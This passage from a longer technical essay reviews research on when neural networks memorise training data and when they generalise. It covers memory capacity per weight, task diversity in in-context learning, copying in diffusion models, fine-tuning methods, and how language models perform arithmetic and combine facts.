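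The researchers looked for the cause of the slowdown in a simpler task that uses a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. When the starting rows are completely random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. But in any small sample, one neighbour does give a slight clue by accident, and these clues fade as the sample grows. The researchers suspected that networks use them as a first step towards the rule.

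They tested this by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones. In a row with 14 ones, the new cell is 1 about 32% of the time when its left neighbour is 1, and about 74% of the time when that neighbour is 0. When the dataset was large, networks trained on these lopsided rows needed far fewer updates to learn to handle ordinary random rows. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, removing the accidental clues from the first step made the training data slower to fit, on average. The lopsided rows also changed other features of the data, and nobody has measured comparable clues in the DNA task. Still, the experiments suggest that the contents of a dataset can matter as much as its size, and that a crude heuristic may sometimes help a network find the rule.

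### How much a network can store

There is also a limit to how much a network can memorise. Morris and colleagues arrived at their figure of about 3.6 bits per weight by using strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Choosing among 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they counted the bits that the model's predictions saved in encoding the strings:

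bits memorised = 704 × (number of strings) − (bits still needed with the model's help)

As the number of strings increased, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off, and the highest value was taken as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights could hold 25.1 million bits (3.1 megabytes), equivalent to about 36,000 of the strings. This is 3.65 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

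Other methods give lower values. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. The 0.78 bits per weight in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* came from small transformers of six widths, whose capacity also grew roughly in proportion to their number of weights.

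When random data exceed a model's capacity, the model leaves the excess unlearned. Ordinary text is different because its sentences share patterns that the model can learn instead. Morris and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on increasing amounts of text from the web. Each model mostly memorised until the data reached its capacity, and its predictions on unseen text got worse as the data approached that limit. Beyond the limit, memorisation of individual passages declined and predictions on unseen text began to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can't store every passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

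The researchers also gave models the first half of a training passage to see whether they could complete it. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage. Models trained on large ones completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so even an exact completion was not evidence of memorisation. The researchers had removed duplicates from the text, so this finding does not cover passages such as a famous speech that appears thousands of times in a real training set.

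Limited capacity doesn't fully explain why networks learn rules. The transformer in Varma and colleagues' experiments has roughly 230,000 weights, so even at 0.78 bits per weight it could store about 180,000 bits. The complete table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits. The network had room to memorise the table twice, but it still switched to a rule for computing the sums because the rule needed smaller weights. A shortage of space forces a network to use common patterns, but weight decay can favour a rule long before space runs out. On tasks with no useful pattern, such as matching basketball players to their teams, only capacity matters.

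### Variety as distinct from volume

A dataset can be huge and still contain only a few kinds of task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) separated dataset size from task variety in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

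Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The model saw inputs, also lists of eight numbers, and had to predict the outputs. The researchers produced each output by multiplying each number in the input by the matching number in the hidden list, summing the products, and adding noise. They trained transformers on M different tasks, always with fresh inputs, so the number of examples could grow without limit while the number of tasks stayed fixed.

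One way to do well in training is to memorise the M tasks, compare the prompt with each, and take an average that favours the best matches. Another is to work out the hidden list from the prompt alone, using a standard statistical method called ridge regression. The estimates are

memorising: w = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

general: w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where wᵢ is the i-th training task, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the prompt, σ² is the amount of noise, I is the identity matrix, and X and y are the inputs and outputs in the prompt.

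Suppose a version with a single number instead of eight has only two training tasks, "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3". The model then gets a new task, "multiply by 2.4". Its prompt gives 2.4 for an input of 1 and 4.8 for an input of 2, and the model must predict the output for an input of 3, which is 7.2. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiments, the memorising strategy picks "multiply by 3" as the closest match and predicts 9.0. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 2.29 and predicts 6.9. More examples in the prompt would bring ridge regression closer to 7.2, but the memorising strategy would stay at 9.0.

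With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their behaviour moved towards ridge regression. From about a thousand tasks up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more examples of the same tasks made the models worse at new ones. Above that threshold, more examples made them better. These better models were in a sense failing at their training objective, since a model that memorised every task would have scored better on the training tasks.

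The threshold depended on the model as well as the data. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. More weight decay also lowered it, but reduced accuracy somewhat. In modular addition, the strength of weight decay did not change the critical dataset size, but that result may not extend beyond arithmetic. When the hidden lists had 16 numbers instead of eight, the threshold rose only to about 32,000 tasks, and with 32 numbers it rose to about 65,000. This is encouraging for generalisation, because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list, and a model that had to see something close to every possible task would have needed vastly more.

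### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a formula for the mixture of these two strategies. They treat training as the gradual weighing of evidence. The memorising strategy fits the training data better, while the general one is simpler, and a network starts with a preference for simple solutions. Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

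S = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

share of the memorising strategy = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising strategy predicts the training data. C is the penalty for that strategy's extra complexity. The researchers estimate it by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and comparing the sizes. The memorising strategy has to include every training task, so C grows with the number of tasks. The model's prediction is an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by their shares. The researchers set the constants α and γ, and a third constant used in C, by fitting the formula to a model's behaviour.

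This example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and its other values are also invented. With 100 tasks, the memorising strategy has an advantage of ΔL = 0.10 and a penalty of C = 10. After 10,000 steps, S = 100 × 0.10 − 10 = 0, so the two strategies have equal shares. With 200 tasks, the memorising strategy's advantage falls to 0.08, because its predictions get closer to those of the general strategy, and its penalty rises to 16. After the same 10,000 steps, S = 100 × 0.08 − 16 = −8, and its share is only 0.03%. The strategies would reach equal shares after 40,000 steps, so doubling the number of tasks quadruples the time before memorising takes over.

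Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the models' outputs accurately without looking at the weights. They fitted only three constants in the formula across 11 training runs for each setting. The average R² was 0.97 for the regression task. Predictions were similarly accurate for two other tasks, estimating the contents of an urn from a sample of balls and sorting items into two classes.

The formula also gives a different account of the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above it, further training brings a model only closer to the general strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their models drifted slowly towards memorising. On their view, the switch to memorising above the threshold may come too late for an experiment to catch, or might never come if there are so many tasks that the two strategies give nearly the same answers.

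Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on prompts from the training tasks and leave its extension to new tasks for later work. Assuming that the mixture stays the same on unfamiliar tasks, a model with equal shares would answer the "multiply by 2.4" prompt with about 7.9, midway between 9.0 and 6.9.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings with only two plausible strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a case with four. The transformers learned to continue sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They could recall rules from training or estimate a rule from the prompt, and in each case they could use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. When there were few training rules, a model briefly matched the memorising strategy based on single symbols before settling on the better pair-based one. Wurgaft and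 colleagues think their approach would extend to cases like this.

### Predicting a system from its data

A small network learning arithmetic will probably fail on unseen sums, however good its training score, if it has far fewer examples than the critical size. If it has well over that number, it will probably generalise, and the fitted law gives a rough idea of when. For in-context learning of simple regression, the number of different tasks predicts the outcome better than the number of examples. These predictions rely on earlier experiments with the same kind of task, because nobody can yet work out the critical size or the diversity threshold for a new task from its description alone.

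The capacity measurements are the easiest to apply to large models. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes). Morris and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes). That is one bit of storage for every 520 tokens, so the model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. But the largest model measured had 20 million weights, so this calculation extends the measurements by a factor of 400.

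Morris and colleagues did test a related law on larger models. It predicts how well someone could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the law predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for a model with 1.5 billion weights at three dataset sizes, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between size and storage to estimate how many weights a closed model has from its factual knowledge. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model shown to store 400 billion bits would need at least 100 billion weights at 4 bits per weight, or 200 billion at 2.

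The other laws are much harder to apply to a large language model. Varma and colleagues expect such a model to contain many circuits, so each ability might have its own critical size, and the total amount of text would not show which abilities had passed theirs. For example, the model might have seen millions of English plurals but only a dozen examples of some obscure legal procedure. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them. Most of these small networks also trained on the same data repeatedly, which language models seldom do.

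It is unclear even whether making a model larger favours memorisation or generalisation. Kataria's wider networks generalised slightly sooner. In the regression experiments, larger transformers needed more varied data to generalise, at least up to a point, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns how long a network takes to learn a rule and the other two concern which strategy a model uses. But they don't clearly show what happens when developers make a model a thousand times larger and also change its data.

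These results partly support Gillen's argument about research. He supposed that a capable system would have practised on thousands of variants in thousands of contexts, and in the regression experiments that sort of variety did lead models to a general method. But all the new tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, and every one was a weighted sum of eight numbers. The experiments therefore held out tasks in the way an ordinary test holds out examples. We can't tell from them how the models would do if the outputs depended on the squares of the inputs, which is closer to the kind of change a researcher faces when an old method stops working.

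## When longer training leads back to memorisation

In the grokking experiments, longer training took networks from stored answers to a general rule, but other networks learn something general first and memorise later. An observer therefore can't infer from longer training alone which way a system has moved along the spectrum.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues described this reverse order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), a response to the random-label experiment. They trained many copies of a network, with different starting weights, for a single pass through the data. On real images, the copies tended to agree about which examples were easy and which were hard, as one would expect if they were learning patterns that many examples share. On random data, no example was consistently much easier than the others. When some labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out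 images rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the false labels.

Suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels in a ten-class set of photographs with random ones. A tenth of the replacements are right by chance, so 18% of the labels are wrong. A network that has learned only what each class looks like will match 82% of the labels, and it can match more only by memorising wrong ones. The network learns the patterns first because all the correctly labelled photographs of cats push its weights towards recognising cats, while no other photographs reinforce a particular wrong label.

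### What a diffusion model learns

This order matters most for diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. In training, the network learns to estimate the original image from a copy with random noise added. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, using the network's estimate at each step.

The training error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. For a finite set of training images, we can write down the estimate that makes this error as small as possible:

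best estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the noisy image, xᵢ is the i-th training image and σ is the amount of noise. The memorising strategy for in-context regression takes the same kind of average, but over stored tasks instead of stored images.

Suppose a training set contains two one-pixel images, with brightness 2 and 6, and a noisy pixel has brightness 5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, either image could easily have produced the noisy pixel, and the best estimate of the original brightness is 4.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is 5.93, and with 0.5 it is 6.00 to two decimal places. As the noise shrinks, the estimate approaches one of the training images, so a model that fitted its training data perfectly would end up reproducing that data.

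A classifier can label every training photograph correctly and still label new ones well, but a diffusion model can't fully memorise its training images and still generate new ones, as Marion and Wu (2026) emphasise in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. Any diffusion model that produces new images has stopped short of the best possible training score, either because the network can't represent the solution that achieves it or because training hasn't reached that solution.

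### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long training takes to reach memorisation. They trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted the copies. A picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

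The networks began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. They began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. With 1,024 images, a network made no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its pictures were copies at 1.62 million. The two rules give the following approximate times.

| Training images | Good pictures from step | Copies from step | Steps between |
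|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 | 154,000 | 54,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 614,000 | 514,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,229,000 | 1,129,000 |

Doubling the data from 1,024 to 2,048 images makes the safe interval about two and a half times as long, because the network starts copying later but takes just as long to produce good pictures. With fewer than about 330 images there would be no safe interval, because the network would start copying before its pictures were good.

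*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently reports the same proportional delay and attributes it to each image's share of the average error. The general look of a face depends on all the images together, so the network learns it equally fast from 1,000 faces or 10,000. To copy one face, the network must also learn a sharp correction that applies only to noisy pictures very close to that face. In a set of n images, that correction affects about 1/n of the training error, so the pressure to learn it halves when the dataset doubles. Favero and colleagues derive this for one simplified learner, and Bonnaire and colleagues derive it for another.

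The delay also appeared in image networks with about 500 million weights and in a diffusion model that generates text. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common, and started both from the same random noise. Early in training, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Once copying began, their outputs diverged, each towards its own training set. The early similarity is better evidence of generalisation than a count of copies, since it shows that what the networks had learned by then didn't depend on which faces they had seen.

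Their third kind of data came from an invented grammar with five levels of rules, from local spelling-like rules up to the structure of a whole string. They trained the network on 1,024 examples, but learning every level takes about 10,000. It learned the lower levels, so its strings were locally correct but wrong overall. Errors at the deepest levels became rare only when the network began to copy training examples. This late rise in the share of well-formed strings could be mistaken for grokking by anyone who didn't compare the strings with the training set.

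### Capacity, batch size and learning rate

Marion and Wu varied training more widely, using 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, the small photographs from the random-label experiment, and networks of 3 million to 201 million weights. They separated novelty, meaning that the generated pictures aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning that they resemble the real distribution. Pure noise, for example, is perfectly novel but has no fidelity.

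More data delayed copying and improved the best fidelity a network reached before copying began. Larger networks also reached better fidelity, but started copying sooner. So Marion and Wu argue that the ratio of network size to dataset size alone can't explain the results, since adding weights isn't simply the reverse of adding data. Bonnaire and colleagues had found that doubling a network's width roughly halved both of their training times, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. They also expect that above some dataset size copying never happens, because the network isn't flexible enough to represent the sharp corrections for so many images. With 32,768 faces, error on held-out images was still close to training error after 11 million steps.

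Smaller batches (fewer examples processed in each training step) and higher learning rates also improved fidelity before copying set in. Theories of why such settings help mostly describe the end result of training, whereas these gains came partway through.

Studies disagree about how batch size affects when copying begins. In Marion and Wu's experiments, doubling the batch halved the number of steps before copying, so copying began after a fixed number of passes through the data, as if repetition were the cause. But when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, making each step one pass, doubling the dataset still doubled the number of passes before copying. Favero and colleagues also report that the number of steps before copying hardly changes between small batches and full ones. The three groups used different networks and ranges of batch size, and none of them explains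 the disagreement. It is therefore unclear whether to count steps or passes when predicting when a model will start to copy.

Common measures of image quality are little help in detecting copying, because they compare the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and copies match those statistics well. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between a model's distance from its training images and its distance from held-out images, even as it went from producing new pictures to producing copies. Both distances also fell, rose and fell again during training, which nobody had predicted and they could not explain. They did not see this in similar experiments on ImageNet. The error on held-out images did show when copying began, though it is a poor guide to how good the pictures look.

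Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that dataset size keeps large diffusion models from memorising in practice. With so much data, copying would start only after more training than anyone can afford. That can't be true of every image, because researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. The explanation by Favero and colleagues suggests that duplication is one reason. An image that appears 100 times counts 100 times as much in the average error as an image that appears once, so the network should learn to copy it much sooner.

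### Pictures that are neither copies nor new

Diffusion models pass through a stage between copying and generating freely that has some behaviour of its own. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) predicted this stage in *Memorization to Generalization* from the theory of associative memories, an older kind of network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged versions. We can picture such a memory as a landscape with a hollow for each stored pattern. A damaged pattern starts on a slope and rolls down into the nearest hollow.

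The classic version, the Hopfield network, can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. As a network approaches this limit, the patterns interfere with one another and hollows appear that match no stored pattern. Researchers call these hollows spurious states and spent decades treating them as faults to be removed, as Pham (2026) recounts in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*.

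Pham and colleagues looked for such states in diffusion models by generating a set of pictures larger than the training set and searching for near-duplicates in both sets.

| Kind of picture | Near-duplicate in the training set | Near-duplicate among the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | yes | yes |
| Spurious | no | yes |
| Generalised | no | no |

One model, trained on small pictures of clothing in which shirts had two sleeves or none, repeatedly generated the same one-sleeved shirt from different starting noise. A memorised picture would recur in the same way, but this one wasn't in the training data. Such pictures were most common at dataset sizes where generalised pictures were replacing memorised ones, and they became rarer as the dataset grew further. Wider networks, which can memorise more, went through this transition at larger dataset sizes.

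A simple blend of memorising and generalising would not produce new pictures that repeat. Suppose a model copied a training image half the time and made up a new picture the other half. Almost all the repeated pictures in its output would be copies of training images. The one-sleeved shirt isn't an average of two training images either, since averaging a shirt with sleeves and one without gives two faint sleeves. Some spurious states may be averages, but Pham and colleagues don't claim that they all are.

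Knowing how a model behaves when it memorises and when it generalises may therefore not be enough to predict what it does in between. The networks that levelled off partway in modular addition may have been blends of a table and a rule, but other intermediate systems may not be. In practice, someone who compares generated pictures only with the training set will count a spurious picture as a success.

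Pham and colleagues found more spurious pictures when the generated set was eight times the size of the training set than when it was four times the size, though the count still rose and fell. For Stable Diffusion, a full search for duplicates was impractical, so they could only identify likely candidates from the shape of the landscape around them. They moved their models across the boundary by adding data, so their experiments don't show that a model trained for too long passes through the same states on its way back to copying, though this is plausible. The timing also doesn't prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

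### Repeated text and fading in-context learning

Language models also learn differently from text they see many times. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic repeated 0.1% of a training set 100 times, so that it made up about a tenth of what the model read, with the other 90% seen only once. A model with 800 million weights trained this way did no better than a model half its size trained without the repetition. The damage was particularly severe in the circuits that continue a pattern found earlier in the prompt, which work even on text the model has never seen.

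The harm was greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that at these amounts the model can memorise the repeated text but must use much of its capacity to do so. With some amounts of repetition, the loss on unseen text rose midway through training, even though most of the training text was new.

Repeating a whole dataset several times is much less harmful. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, up to four passes are almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes help less and less, and eventually not at all. An observer would therefore want to know both how long training lasted and how unevenly the text was repeated.

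Longer training can also lead a model to recall stored answers instead of working them out. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They gave small transformers sequences of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one more character to label. A model could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could recall the label from its weights. Both methods gave the right answer in training, so the researchers tested the models on prompts that gave the characters new labels, where only in-context learning would work.

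In-context learning appeared first and then faded, while performance on the training task kept improving. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed that the model was losing the ability to use new labels. A penalty on large weights seemed to make in-context learning last longer.

The fading fits the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which memorising can overtake the general strategy late in training. MacDermott expects more capable systems to store the results of work they once did on the spot, and the fading is a small example of this. But the models that showed it were trained on the same characters again and again, so recall could eventually answer every training question. Recall is less useful to a system that keeps getting questions with new answers, which is the kind of system Gillen's argument is about.

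### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further, and the common methods include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In RL, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods in a 2025 paper and gave their conclusion in its title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

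One task is a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, an 8, a 5 and an ace, the training rule gives 10 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 24. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the player needs another solution, such as (13 − 8) × 5 − 1. In another task, the model navigated streets from written descriptions and had to switch from directions such as "north" to ones such as "left".

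On the changed navigation task, the model's accuracy was 80.8% before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning, and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On the changed card game, the corresponding figures were 11.5%, 15.0% and 3.4%. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found the model needed to produce answers in a usable format.

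Later replies dispute the general conclusion. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues blame much of the failure on training prompts that never varied. If every training prompt gives the same rule for face cards, a model can score perfectly without reading the rule, just as the network that sorted stars from moons could ignore shape. When the researchers varied the instructions, supervised fine-tuning generalised well to instructions the model hadn't seen. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the training answers also helped models with harder versions of the task, such as hands of five cards.

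In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin, Luan and colleagues found that accuracy on the changed task peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined. (OOD, for "out of distribution", refers to inputs under a distribution shift.) The usual training and test losses didn't show where the peak was. Reinforcement learning mostly restored what the model had lost, but it could not do so fully if the supervised stage had gone on too long. On this account, a comparison between the two methods depends on when the supervised training stopped.

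These replies weaken the slogan more than they weaken the original measurements. Supervised fine-tuning on uniform prompts did produce a model that failed to adapt when the rule changed. But an observer can't infer that failure from the method without also knowing how varied the prompts were and how long training lasted.

### Why the direction differs

Differences in the training objective explain much of the apparent conflict with grokking. In modular addition, a lookup table and the general rule fit the training data equally well, so weight decay can determine which one the network learns. In a diffusion model, only copying gives the lowest possible error on a finite set of images. Long training therefore pushes the network towards copying, and the network can still produce new images only because this happens slowly.

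Noise in the data can break the tie in addition as well. Suppose a rule for sums needs squared weights of 500 in total and each memorised exception needs another 0.5, as in the earlier example of circuit efficiency. Now make 100 of 5,000 training answers wrong, and suppose that each wrong answer costs the rule an error of 5, or 0.1 on average over the whole set. Memorising all 100 exceptions removes that error and adds 50 to the squared weights. The total loss falls if

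(λ/2) × 50 < 0.1

which means a weight decay λ below 0.004. With weaker weight decay, training favours the rule plus the exceptions, and with stronger weight decay it favours the rule alone. On clean data, the strength of weight decay made no such difference.

Regularisation, such as weight decay, can favour either the rule or the memorised table. It favoured the table in the ungrokking experiments, where the training set had shrunk, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments the penalty favoured the rule by prolonging in-context learning.

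A diffusion model without the capacity to represent the sharp corrections for all its images won't copy them, however long it trains. Spare capacity alone doesn't make a network memorise, though, as modular addition shows. In a large language model, these conditions probably differ from one ability to another. The same months of training could improve its rule for English plurals and also make it memorise, word for word, a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages.

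## Recall, heuristics and algorithms within one language model

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task, so each could be placed at one point between memorising and generalising. A language model learns thousands of tasks from the same text. MacDermott thinks one system can sit at different points on this range for different tasks, and researchers have found good evidence of this for facts, arithmetic and logic. A model can even use a fact to answer one question but fail to use it for another.

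### Why an accurate system has to store rare cases

Memorising particular cases can be part of generalising well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many real datasets a system must memorise some cases to come close to the best possible accuracy on new inputs. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes photographs of many species from different distances and angles. A few subpopulations are common, and the many rare ones make up the "long tail" of the data. Feldman assumes that a system may do badly on a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.

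Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs, and 1,000 of them are the only example of their subpopulation. Of these, 500 come from subpopulations that each account for one photograph in 50,000, and the other 500 are oddities that will practically never recur. If one stored example is enough to get its whole subpopulation right, storing the useful 500 adds 500/50,000, or one percentage point, to accuracy on new photographs. But a single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is, so the system has to store all 1,000 to gain the full point. It also has to store rare examples with wrong labels, because it has nothing to check the labels against.

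Feldman measures how far a system has memorised a training example by asking what would have happened without it:

memorisation of example i = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

This is broader than memorisation in the strict sense, because a stored photograph of a rare bird may also help with other photographs of that bird. Feldman calculates how much worse a system does if it doesn't store such examples, using a standard long-tailed distribution in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and a system that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible system.

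Testing the theory directly would mean removing each example in turn and retraining, which would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image.

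When the researchers removed the training images in these pairs and trained again, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it from those 888 images. So the memorised images helped mainly with a few test images that resembled them. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, which reflect how people collected the photographs more than how models learn. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike. On handwritten digits, which vary much less, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs.

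*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation may also help by letting a system combine rare things it has memorised. If Feldman is right, compressing a model or otherwise limiting its memory should make it fail first on rare cases, and a good average score could hide these failures.

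### Arithmetic from many heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models do short sums without special training for it. It covers four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

To find the parts that matter, they gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component with what that component had produced for a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, the component was important. They repeated this for every attention head and every layer of neurons. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the final position in the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the model produced the answer. The circuit they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on sums it got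 right. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. They matched 91% of the neurons to a recognisable pattern, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It can't single out 158 by itself, but other neurons raise the scores of other sets of answers that also include 158.

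The table shows how such rules could combine, with each rule adding one point to every answer it favours. Only the first rule comes from the study, and the others are invented.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 140 and 165 | Even | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
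| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the rule for 140 to 165 failed to respond to this sum, 158 would tie with 168, and the model might be wrong by ten. These rules overlap and don't always respond when they should, unlike the pair of heuristics in the two-digit addition example, which determined every answer exactly.

To test whether the rules produce the answers, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which that rule applied, and by less on other sums. Disabling neurons from several rules that apply to a particular sum did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

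Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for why the model gets some sums wrong. The one that fitted somewhat better was that the rules support the right answer more weakly in those sums. The right answer did get slightly less total support when the model was wrong, but the difference was small, so it probably doesn't explain every error. The other explanation was that too few rules apply to those sums, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the sums with wrong answers had more applicable rules on average. A tester therefore couldn't predict the errors by looking for gaps in the list of rules.

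The rules built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from its training. From the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, removing the rules for a sum ruined the model's answer, and the researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. This differs from modular addition, where a general circuit replaced a lookup table. It is closer to the gradual accumulation that Shah describes, except that the rules showed no sign of turning into column addition by the end of training.

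The finding may depend on how a model receives numbers. Column addition works on single digits, but these models receive "226" as one unit, so a model that receives each digit separately might learn a different method. The researchers also chose the categories of rule themselves, and a neuron that fits one might belong to a more orderly computation that they didn't recognise.

### Combining stored facts

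Many questions require a model to combine facts it has stored. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts in order to know exactly what each network had seen. One task was composition, for example completing "Barack's wife was born in" from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The network had to answer without writing down any steps.

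The main experiment used 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The network trained on all the facts and on many two-step conclusions drawn from 95% of them, the practised facts. It saw the remaining 5%, the unpractised facts, only one at a time. Wang and colleagues then tested it on new conclusions from practised facts, a held-out test, and on conclusions from unpractised facts, a distribution shift.

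When training accuracy passed 99%, after about 14,000 steps, the network still got fewer than one in ten of the new conclusions from practised facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. It still got none of the conclusions from unpractised facts right after 2 million steps.

The researchers traced both results to the network's layers. Early in training, the network seems to store each conclusion separately, linking the whole question directly to its answer. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce "Michelle", and the upper layers look up her year of birth. Information moves through a transformer's layers in only one direction, so the upper layers can't send "Michelle" back down to look up a fact stored there. They need their own copy of the fact, and they acquire one only if the fact was the second step of a conclusion seen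 in training. Unpractised facts never were, so the network can complete "Michelle was born in" but can't use the same fact to finish the sentence about Barack's wife.

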